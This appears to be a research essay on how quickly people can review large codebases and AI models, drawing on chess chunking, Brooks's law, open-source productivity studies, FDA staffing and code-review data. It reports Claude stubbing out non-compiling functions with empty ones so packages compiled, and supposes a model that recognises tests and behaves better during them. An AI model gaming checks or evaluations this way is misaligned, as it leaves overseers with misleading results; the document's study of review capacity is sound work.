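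The number is also rough. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, and lists speech at 13 in one row and 39 in another. This hardly matters for their purpose, which is to explain a hundred-million-fold gap, but a factor of four could turn a three-month review into a year-long one.

More importantly, bits don't measure understanding. A typist can copy a manuscript without understanding it. A hundred random digits contain about 332 bits, which would take around half a minute to absorb at this rate, while a short equation contains far fewer bits but may take a student a week to understand. The figure is better read as a rough limit on how fast someone can consciously take in information than as an estimate of how long they need to understand it.

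### How experts get round the limits

Experts can hold more in four chunks because their chunks are bigger. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let a master, a strong club player and a beginner look at positions from real games for five seconds each. Of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 back on the right squares from memory, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

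The sample was only three players, but the result matched earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Later experiments broadly agree, though strong players usually keep a small advantage on random boards. De Groot also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but choose better ones to consider. A master sees a king, three pawns and a knight as one familiar arrangement, while a beginner sees five separate pieces.

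Chase and Simon attribute this skill to years of constant practice. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, support the usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. The critic Dennis Holding thought half as many or fewer might be enough. The theory behind the estimate assumes that a new chunk takes about eight seconds to learn, so learning 50,000 would take only 111 hours. Most of those years must therefore have gone to something else, presumably seeing the patterns often enough and learning what each one means for the game.

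Chunks also transfer imperfectly. Gobet and Simon showed chess players mirror images of real positions. Players recalled these less well than the unreflected positions, even though reflection preserves every attack and defence, which suggests that they remember particular pieces on particular squares. In a computer simulation of the same task, swapping left and right cut recall from 65 to 53 per cent.

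Pertti Saariluoma, whose experiments Gobet and Simon discuss, assembled chess positions from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its usual place on the board. Players recalled these about as well as real positions. So experts can recall the parts very well without any picture of the whole. A reviewer could likewise find every part of a system familiar without noticing that they lack a picture of the whole.

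People who have studied language models for years presumably have chunks too, such as the usual ways a model cheats on a test. How much these help with the next model depends on how different it is from earlier ones. Relearning needn't take years. People who practise reading upside-down or mirrored text get back to roughly normal speed after many hours.

### How long programmers need

The best field evidence on how professionals understand large systems comes from software. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia et al., 2018) recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers over 3,148 working hours. They spent about 58 per cent of their time on comprehension, which included reading code, watching a program run and looking things up on the web. Senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones, as one would expect if they recognised more of the code as familiar chunks.

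*Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) found that the number of tasks a new developer finished each month levelled off after a few months in small and medium projects, and after up to a year in a large one. But when Zhou and Mockus accounted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years. Developers also kept moving on to tasks that mattered more to the system as a whole. Some of this may reflect trust, since managers decide who gets the important work, but the findings do suggest that people can work on a system long before they understand it.

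### Reading half a million lines

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the old code at 535,496 lines without comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. After 11 days the new version passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner made it the main version. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

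Suppose a careful reader manages 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, or 1,200 lines a day. At that rate, the old code would take 446 working days to read, or nearly two years.

The rate of 300 lines an hour is only an assumption. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), who studied how well programmers find defects in code, judged 200 lines an hour or less to be an effective rate for one reviewer. The new code is also longer than the old code, and had reached about 780,000 lines by July.

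| Lines an hour | Working days to read the old code | Working days to read the new code | Readers needed to finish the new code in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,339 | 1,950 | 178 |
| 200 | 669 | 975 | 89 |
| 300 | 446 | 650 | 60 |
| 500 | 268 | 390 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 134 | 195 | 18 |

Even at 1,000 lines an hour, one person would be months behind. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, more than the 300-line reader could get through in a day.

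That reader spends 12 seconds on each line. If a line has 30 characters and code is about as predictable as English, a person taking in 10 bits a second could read it in three seconds. Most of the time must go on working out what the line does and what else it affects. Already knowing the system would help with that much more than reading faster.

Forty readers could get through the old code in just over 11 days, because reading can be divided almost perfectly. But each would have read only about 13,400 lines, one fortieth of the whole. Forty parts make 780 pairs, and nobody would have read both parts of any pair. Connections between parts mattered in Bun. When Sumner split the program into about 100 packages, the trickiest errors came from circular dependencies between them.

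After two years, the lone reader would have forgotten much of what they read in the first months, and other programmers would have changed it since. So the choice isn't between one person who knows everything and forty who each know a little.

 At this size, anybody who understands the system has to do it through some kind of compressed description.

### Relying on summaries and tests

Compression is also the best objection to the arithmetic above, because nobody needs to read every line if they have good summaries, clear divisions between parts, and tests that fail when something breaks. A good summary gives readers a chunk they would otherwise have to form themselves.

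Sumner read a lot of the code, with old and new side by side, but relied mainly on tests and on reviews by Claude. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks and was written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. Separate copies of Claude, whose only job was to find faults, reviewed each change. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies and that the tests were actually running.

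The rewrite went well. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one, and Sumner knows of 19 new bugs, all since fixed. But Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand over a year, and he told Claude to keep its structure, so anyone who understood the old code could follow the new code.

Most of the 19 faults occurred where that familiarity was misleading, because code that looked the same behaved differently in the two languages. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also did necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the finished program, so the work was no longer done. A fluent reader of Zig could easily have missed the problem.

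Another fault shows more clearly what a reader can miss by relying on tests. Claude had put in a temporary value, labeled as such in a comment, and nobody replaced it. That value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. All the tests passed, so their results gave no hint of the problem, and real projects then hit the limit. Someone reading that line of code would have had a fair chance of questioning it.

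Summaries can also be true and still leave out a problem. When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. "The package compiles" would have been a true summary, but it would have left out the empty functions. Sumner was reading the output, noticed them, and changed the reviewers' instructions, which stopped the replacements within hours.

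A person who works from summaries can still inspect any particular part with little effort, but they may not know where to look because they haven't seen what the summary left out. How much they learn from a summary also depends on what they already know. Jiang points out that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge when speaker and listener already share it. Sumner might learn as much from one sentence about how Bun frees memory as from pages of code, while a newcomer would learn much less from the same sentence.

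Bun is close to the ideal case for this approach, because the new program was supposed to do exactly what the old one did. A new AI model is supposed to have new abilities. Its reviewers don't have a million checks that describe correct behaviour, and nobody wrote its inner workings by hand, so more of their understanding has to come from predicting what it will do and finding out where they were wrong.

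## When does adding people speed up a project, and when does it slow it down?

Brooks (1975) concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," although adding people is the obvious remedy when a system is too big for one person to read in time. Programmers now call his conclusion Brooks's law. Brooks drew on his time managing OS/360, the operating system IBM built in the 1960s for a new family of computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years. It still came out late, at several times the estimated cost, and didn't perform very well until several releases later.

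Brooks's law covers only software projects that are already late, and Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". He did not claim that a project should start with as few people as possible. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, points out that if a year-long project starts with five people instead of three, each person does a little less but the group does more. Adding two people at the end of the second month is probably fine too. McConnell also asks what "later" means. If the original estimate was half of what the job needed, the project was going to overrun anyway, and the new people may be blamed for a bad forecast.

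Many managers ignore the law. McConnell cites a British study of projects that had overrun their schedule or budget by more than 30 per cent. About half of the managers in the study had tried adding staff.

### Why newcomers can slow a project down

Brooks mainly objected to measuring work in person-months, because a project's cost grows in proportion to people multiplied by months but its progress doesn't. Twelve people can pick as much cotton in one month as one person can in twelve, because they don't need to talk to each other. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months however many women are involved. Brooks thought many software tasks were also sequential because of debugging, where a programmer often can't see the next fault until they have fixed the last one.

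Most jobs lie in between. People can divide them, but then have to spend time on training and communication. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, usually from someone who would otherwise be doing the work. Training time grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication can grow faster. In the worst case, which the b term in Gunther's formula describes, every pair of people has to communicate, and n people make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and twenty make 190.

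In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. At the end of that month, the five trained people have seven person-months left to do in one month, so they will miss the deadline.

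The team of five would still beat the original three, who would have needed until the end of month five. Five people can do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish at 4.4 months. If the project loses another three person-months somewhere, the new staff bring no benefit and it finishes exactly as late as it would have without them. Brooks thinks it does lose that much, because the team has to divide the work five ways instead of three, throws away some finished work, and needs longer to test the result, but he doesn't put a number on these losses. The project becomes later only if the losses are bigger still, or if the manager panics and repeats the cycle.

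So training alone doesn't produce Brooks's law in his own example, and a lot depends on how much work people lose when they redivide a job halfway through. They might lose very little when the job is reviewing an AI model. If a new reviewer takes on half of a colleague's list of tests, the finished tests still count. But if they take on half of an unfinished inquiry, they first have to find out what the colleague was thinking.

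Brooks recommended giving a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Reviewing a model is more like testing than coding, and he considered testing the part of the schedule most affected by sequential constraints.

### Keeping the design in a few heads

Brooks wanted as few minds as possible to design a system, partly because much of the cost of a large project goes on communication and repairing the effects of misunderstandings. He also cited a study in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. But a small team of excellent people is too slow for a very large system. Brooks imagined ten programmers who were each seven times as productive as average, and who became another seven times as productive because they needed to communicate less. They would still have taken ten years to build OS/360.

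His remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, an idea he took from the computer scientist Harlan Mills. One person, the "surgeon", designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A less experienced "copilot" knows all the code and argues with the surgeon about the design. The other eight are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Twenty such teams would employ 200 people, but only the 20 surgeons would need to agree on the overall design. That would leave 190 pairs of people to coordinate instead of 19,900.

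A laboratory could organise an investigation of a model in the same way, with one investigator deciding what to try next while others build the test software, run it and keep the records. AI agents could presumably do much of the supporting work. Sumner's rewrite of Bun, in which one engineer supervised dozens of copies of Claude, was organised somewhat like this. This approach speeds up the work the investigator can hand over, but not the investigator's own thinking.

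### Tasks that groups do well and badly

Psychologists had found that groups lose effort even in work much simpler than programming. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men pulled on a rope and found that eight men together pulled only about four times as hard as one. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the American psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' abilities and what it does achieve. Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, as when the men don't all pull at the same moment, and some from people trying less hard when others share the work.

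The most a group could achieve depends on the task. In an additive task, such as reading AI agents' logs or running a long list of test prompts, the members' contributions add up. Extra reviewers nearly always help with this work, even if each does somewhat less than they would alone.

In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any one member does. If one reviewer finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, the group has found it, provided that the others recognise how serious it is. Each extra person improves the chances of success, but by less than the one before.

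A conjunctive task goes only as well as the weakest member does it. For example, if reviewers want to keep a secret test's questions out of a model's training data, one careless colleague can spoil the test for everybody. A decision that has to wait for every team's report is also conjunctive. If each team has a 95 per cent chance of reporting on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that every team is on time is about 60 per cent with ten teams and 36 per cent with twenty. Adding people in such cases makes things worse, unless they help the slowest team.

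Working out why a model misbehaved could fall under either of the last two headings. If only one person needs to find the explanation, a bigger team is more likely to include someone who can. But if everyone voting on the model's release has to understand it, the vote has to wait for the slowest of them.

### Testing Brooks's law by simulation

Running the same software project twice with different numbers of people would be expensive, so researchers have simulated it. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the Portability of Quantitative Software Estimation Models*, built a model from published findings and 27 interviews with project managers at five organisations. The model included the delay in hiring, the time newcomers take to become productive, and the time experienced staff spend training them. They then simulated one project under three hiring policies.

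| Hiring policy | Person-days | Duration in days | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire up to the planned number, then only replace people who leave | 3,559 | 488 | 7.3 |
| Add people if the project is late, but grow reluctant well before the end | 3,795 | 430 | 8.8 |
| Keep adding people until much closer to the end | 4,322 | 373 | 11.6 |

Each step towards more hiring raised the cost and made the project finish sooner. Brooks's law therefore didn't hold in this project, but Brooks was right that people and months don't trade evenly. The most aggressive hiring policy used 59 per cent more staff on average than the most cautious one. An even trade would have saved 37 per cent of the time, but the actual saving was 24 per cent.

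In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, a project's cost rose by 22 per cent when everyone split their time between two projects, so that twice as many people supplied the same number of hours. Communication accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase and training for the rest. A laboratory that staffs its reviews with people on half-time loan from other teams might see a similar increase.

A smaller simulation found less benefit from adding people. In *Sociology in Software Engineering*, Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004) simulated eight developers on a job that should have taken about 12 months but was heading for 24. New developers needed six months to become fully productive, and not everybody had to talk to everybody else. When the manager decided after month eight to hire four more, the project finished only marginally sooner. Doubling the workforce saved just one more month. This is surprisingly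 little, since more than half of the project remained when the new people arrived. Caulfield and colleagues suspected another constraint but did not identify it.

Simulations like these can show that Brooks's law isn't inevitable, but their results depend on what the modellers assume about training and communication. QSM, a company that sells project-estimation software, examined its records of real projects and found that large teams did not take notably longer than average. Heavy staffing shortened small projects somewhat, but the benefit had disappeared by the time a program reached 100,000 lines. On big projects, it hurt cost and quality more than it affected the schedule, so managers who judged only by the delivery date could have missed most of the damage. The same could happen with AI reviews. A laboratory would know straight away that a bigger team had finished on time, but might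 not learn for months what the team had overlooked.

### The argument over open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and a record of who changed what and when, so researchers can compare thousands of teams. Two groups at ETH Zurich did this and came to opposite conclusions. Maillart and Sornette (2019) describe both studies in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, although they belong to one of the groups.

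Didier Sornette and colleagues studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day period, they counted the active developers and their changes. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many changes. The exponent ranged from 1 to 3, and tended to fall to 1 or less when more than 30 to 50 people were active.

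Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 contributors each. They defined a team as everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, and measured how many characters the active developers changed each week. In their fit, output per active developer was proportional to team size to the power of −0.36, so each one produced about 22 per cent less when the team was twice as big. But the fit was poor, with team size explaining only 8 per cent of the variation.

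Maillart and Sornette argue that averages are misleading here because a few people do most of the work, often in bursts. To explain its own result, their group had proposed that developers might prompt one another to contribute, or that a larger group might be more likely to include somebody very prolific. A laboratory that hired at random would benefit much less from the second effect than one that could spot the prolific people. The result could also come from busy weeks before a release, when more people turn up and each of them does more. This would look like a benefit of numbers even if nobody was helping anybody else.

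Each group suggested that the other's choice of projects explained the disagreement. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by running each group's method on the other's projects, and the methods evidently mattered more than the projects. By Sornette's method, output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. By Scholtes's method, it grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could test.

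Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently kept only the periods in which the relationship between team size and output was statistically significant, which tends to discard periods in which extra people made hardly any difference. Scholtes's group had included the earliest days of each project, when one or two programmers may upload code they wrote long before, which would make small teams look more productive than they were. The two groups' results had differed by 99 percentage points on the share of projects where output grew faster than team size. Correcting for both biases and using all the projects reduced that gap to 49 points, so about half of the disagreement is still unexplained.

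The most careful of these studies is probably *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), by Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues. They deliberately sampled teams of all sizes, from 2 people to 1,711, across 201 projects with over 3 million recorded changes. People in bigger teams each produced less on all eight measures of output, which included the number of lines, functions and characters changed. After controlling for how people worked together, Gote and colleagues estimated that doubling a team goes with a fall of 22 to 30 per cent in output per person.

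That is a big loss of efficiency, but the doubled team would still produce 40 to 56 per cent more in total. People often cite results like this in support of Brooks's law. The results support his view of person-months, but they don't show that adding people makes a project later. Doubling the team would do that only if output per person fell by more than half.

How much output per person falls can depend on how researchers process the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on ten of the projects, using four different programs to extract the data. With all four, output per person still fell as teams grew, but the size of the fall was less consistent. When output was measured by Halstead effort, an estimate of how much mental work a piece of code requires, doubling a team went with about 57 per cent more total output in the original data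 for these ten projects, but 2 to 14 per cent less in the newly extracted data. Some of the difference may be because Hoess and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the original analysis, as some of the code was missing. The results for a simpler measure, the number of separate changes, were much closer to the original.

The reasons for the fall are even less certain. Gote and colleagues found that teams were more productive when their members edited the code of many different colleagues, but for one of the four programs the relationship was reversed. They also found that teams were less productive when a larger share of their edits were to other people's code, which makes sense because understanding somebody else's work takes time. People who review an AI's work spend nearly all of their time on something they didn't write.

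None of these open-source studies tests Brooks's law directly, because they compare teams of different sizes rather than tracking what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. The contributors are also often volunteers who choose their own tasks. Someone who contributes one small fix a year counts as a team member but takes up hardly any of the others' time.

### More reviewers and faster drug approvals

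The strongest case for hiring comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews companies' new drugs and decides whether they may be sold. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge those companies fees and spend the money on reviewing. The FDA hired hundreds of people, and the typical time to approve a new drug had roughly halved by the end of the decade. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of staff mattered much more than who paid for them. The FDA also accepted deadlines as part of the arrangement, so the extra staff may not explain all of the speedup.

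One reason the newcomers didn't slow everything down is that they joined an agency with many applications to review, rather than a single project that was already late. The FDA also had a backlog of overdue applications, so higher throughput alone could shorten the wait.

The work was also unusually easy to divide. The FDA could hire doctors, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians who already knew their subjects, and only had to teach them its procedures. An application comes in standard sections, so the chemist can read about manufacturing while the statistician checks the trial results. The main questions a review had to answer were also settled. Since 1962 the law had required substantial evidence that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe, and reviewers had decades of practice in deciding what counts as substantial. Somebody still had to combine the specialists' findings,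 but that person knew in advance which questions the findings would address.

Much of this work is checking rather than understanding. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it works, because trials had shown it was effective. If a laboratory could show that an AI model is safe in the same way, by running a fixed set of tests with known pass marks, the FDA's experience would suggest that the laboratory should hire many people.

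But the drug company, not the FDA, runs the trials, usually in three phases over several years, and the results of each phase shape the next. Hiring more people at the FDA didn't shorten that sequence. People who review an AI model often have to produce the evidence as well as judge it, which means inventing a test, looking at the result and inventing a better one.

### Hiring for an unfamiliar model

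A laboratory can avoid the worst effects of Brooks's law by hiring and training reviewers before it needs them, but there may be a limit to how fast it can do so. O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, from a later edition of Brooks's book, gives an estimate by Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories that a large project can sustain growth of about 30 per cent a year. Faster growth strains the informal network through which people share information. At 30 per cent a year, a team needs more than two and a half years to double and almost nine to grow tenfold. The estimate is over fifty years old and only one manager's judgment, but several generations of AI models now appear in the time a team growing at that rate would take to double.

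High turnover would make this harder. Another simulation study, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and settle in can add as much as 40 to 60 per cent to a project's cost and duration.

Experience with earlier models helps new reviewers when the next model behaves in familiar ways, but everybody is a newcomer to unfamiliar behaviour. This removes one source of delay Brooks identified, because there is no expert for the new people to distract. But nobody can divide the work sensibly either, because a manager has to know roughly what the parts of a job are before assigning them. Twenty people who start on a strange behaviour at once may all try the same three ideas.

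A surprise near the end of a review is the closest thing to a late software project. Suppose that a week before the decision, one investigator finds that a model can recognise tests and behaves better during them, and the laboratory offers ten more people. If they all join the inquiry, the investigator will spend much of the week explaining it to them, and the experiments will still have to run in sequence. But the finding also casts doubt on every test the model has already passed. Once the investigator has worked out how to disguise a test, the ten can rewrite and rerun the old tests in parallel, with a page of instructions and very few questions.

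## Do more reviewers find more faults, and can they keep up with AI-written code?

Reviewers can work in parallel most easily when they are looking for separate faults. Each can start straight away, and only one of them has to spot a bug. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, gave a formula for how many faults a group should find. They were studying the problems people have when they use software, but the formula fits any search in which reviewers work independently:

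share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of reviewers, p is the chance that one of them notices a given fault, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all miss it. In the projects that Nielsen and Landauer studied, p averaged 0.31. At that rate, one reviewer finds 31 per cent of the faults, two find 52 per cent, five find 84 per cent and ten find 98 per cent.

Ten reviewers can search at the same time, so their review is more thorough than one person's but takes no longer, as in Gustafson's reply to Amdahl. In theory, one person could match five by going through everything five times, but someone who misses a fault once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

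Different people can also miss a fault for the same reason. The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to notice and that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's. Suppose instead that half of the faults are fairly obvious, so that each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing each one, and the other half are obscure, with a 2 per cent chance. A lone reviewer still finds 31 per cent of the faults on average, but extra reviewers help much less.

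| Reviewers | Share found if all faults are equally visible | Share found if half are obvious and half obscure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99% | 67% |
| 50 | over 99% | 82% |

In the second case it takes 58 reviewers to find what five find in the first. A laboratory that estimated p from its own records would probably overestimate it, because the records would omit most of the obscure faults. It might do better to hire reviewers with different training than to hire more with the same training. A fault that a typical programmer has a 2 per cent chance of noticing could be obvious to a cryptographer.

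The share of problems found also depends on who happens to be in the group. Laura Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the Five-User Assumption*, observed 60 people using a program and then drew random groups of five from them. On average the groups found about 85 per cent of the problems, close to the formula's figure, but one group found only 55 per cent.

If each reviewer reads only one part of a program, p is zero for a fault in how two parts fit together. The chance of finding that fault is then zero, even with ten reviewers.

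Somebody also has to sort the reports. With p at 0.31, ten reviewers will report each fault about three times on average, so roughly two-thirds of their reports will be repeats. Sorting them is easy if the repeats look alike, but harder if three people have described different symptoms of the same bug.

### Given enough eyeballs

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and let anyone on the internet read and improve its code. Raymond meant that if a project has enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

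He saw this as a way around Brooks's law. People hunting for bugs have to talk to whoever coordinates the project but hardly ever to one another, so adding more of them creates little extra communication. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem often isn't the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

Linus's law is difficult to test as Raymond stated it, because whenever a bug stays hidden, a defender can say that too few people looked. For two years until April 2014, a fault known as Heartbleed exposed private data on servers that used OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Anyone could have read the code, but very few people seem to have done so. So the law must at least be about the people who actually read the code, who may be far fewer than those who could.

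Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and colleagues tested the effect of team size in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large-Scale Software Development* (1997). Professional developers were building a commercial product, and the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 to each inspection of new code. They also varied whether one team or two inspected the code and, when there were two, whether the programmer had to fix the faults the first team found before the second team started.

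None of this had a significant effect on how many defects the reviewers found. Some combinations made the inspection take much longer, particularly when the second team had to wait for repairs. The formula predicts that one reviewer would find 31 per cent of the faults and four would find 77 per cent. With so few developers and such varied code, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from bigger teams, but it should have detected a difference that large.

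A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1998), found that the number of defects found depended much more on the reviewers, the code and its author than on how the inspection was organised. A manager with one very good reviewer might therefore gain little by adding three average ones.

In *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared projects at Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, two projects led by Google, and several open-source projects. Despite very different cultures and incentives, the projects had typically settled on two reviewers for each change, apparently independently.

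By the simple formula, a third reviewer would still find new faults. The second adds 21 percentage points to the share found, the third 15 and the fourth 10, though each takes as much time as the first. A company fixing a menu might sensibly stop at two reviewers, but a laboratory testing for ways to get a model to help with a biological weapon should presumably use more, because it has much more to lose from a miss.

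Rigby and Bird also found that reviewing other people's changes increased the number of files a developer knew about by between 66 and 150 per cent, depending on the project. So a second reviewer can be worth having even if they find no faults, because one more person then knows the code.

### When more people go with more faults

*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, 2009) tested Linus's law on security flaws in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit, than files changed by fewer developers.

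This looks very bad for Linus's law, but it has several possible explanations. Each developer who edits a file may add a fault, and may not understand what the previous eight were trying to do. The file itself could be the cause, because a large, complicated file at the centre of the system will have more developers and more bugs. The study also counted known vulnerabilities, and people may know about more of them in busy files because more people look there, as Linus's law predicts. And a developer who changes a file hasn't necessarily reviewed the rest of it.

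Meneely and colleagues (2014) addressed some of these objections in a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They examined 159,254 code reviews and the vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed. Files that more people had reviewed were still more likely to be vulnerable after allowing for file size. However, projects probably assign more reviewers to risky code, which could explain this result.

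The more useful result is that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This fits Porter's follow-up, and is what we would expect if most security flaws are hard for ordinary programmers to spot but fairly easy for a few specialists.

### More code for the same number of people

By 2026, AI coding tools had created something close to a natural experiment by greatly increasing the amount of code that programmers submitted for review, while the number of programmers changed little. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of changes that someone else must approve before it becomes part of the program.

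The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet or never did. In their August version, which covered 718 firms, AI agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Completed work did not increase significantly, and total employment hardly changed.

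The study's November update uses data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new estimates of what happened after firms adopted agents.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
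| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Total time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on reviewing | +43.4% |

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and tasks completed to review. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes a similar result from separate research. Developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software, because people still led the later stages.

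The increase can be much bigger at a company that relies heavily on agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the average change submitted by a person grew by 105.9 per cent in significant lines of code, and the number of changes each developer submitted per month rose by 51 per cent. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer would have been submitting about three times as much code. Agents accounted for over 80 per cent of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta's figures have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about the cause than Chen and Stratton's, but it's hard to think of anything other than agents that would triple a programmer's output in a year.

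### Why approval takes longer

In the Harvard study, review labour rose by 43.4 per cent, almost exactly as much as the number of lines of code. If these estimates are right, firms spent about as long reviewing each line as before. But approval took 56 per cent longer.

Queues can explain part of this. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and work that arrives at random, the average time from submission to approval is:

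turnaround = time to review one change / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. If a review takes two hours and the reviewer is busy 70 per cent of the time, the average turnaround is 6.7 hours. If 20 per cent more work arrives, the reviewer is busy 84 per cent of the time and the average turnaround rises to 12.5 hours, nearly twice as long. As u approaches 1, the turnaround grows without limit. After that, the backlog keeps growing until people read less carefully, skip some reviews or get help.

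Adding reviewers shortens a queue like this very effectively. If the company had 20 per cent more of them, each would again be busy 70 per cent of the time and the turnaround would fall back to 6.7 hours. Different people can review different pull requests at the same time, so the queue is a throughput problem.

Hiring more reviewers shortens active review less than it shortens the wait for a reviewer, because the steps of a review are serial. A reviewer comments, the programmer revises the code, and the reviewer reads it again. The time changes spent in active review rose by about as much as the wait. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than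 on human-written code. Some of the time between rounds is probably also queueing, since a busy reviewer may not return to a revised change until the next day.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 per cent. The levelling off in the first case is the same kind of ceiling as in Amdahl's law, but review sets it only because coding gets faster and review doesn't. Most review work can be divided among people, unlike a truly serial step, so a firm with more capable reviewers would have a higher ceiling.

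### Did people read less carefully?

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without really reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing the Harvard results. Reviewers at the 655 firms wrote more comments on each change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff still cautioned that companies that pay to have their engineering analysed may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures, on which the study had no data.

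Developers' own accounts are less reassuring. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed survey answers from 2,590 more. Keeping up with reviews was harder than before AI-assisted coding for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. Reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before for 47 per cent and less often for 19 per cent. More than half felt more drained by reviewing.

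These answers don't necessarily contradict the Harvard data, because a reviewer could write more comments than before on a change twice as long and still know they had skimmed half of it. But the survey's response rate was only 9 per cent, and people fed up with reviewing may have been keener to answer.

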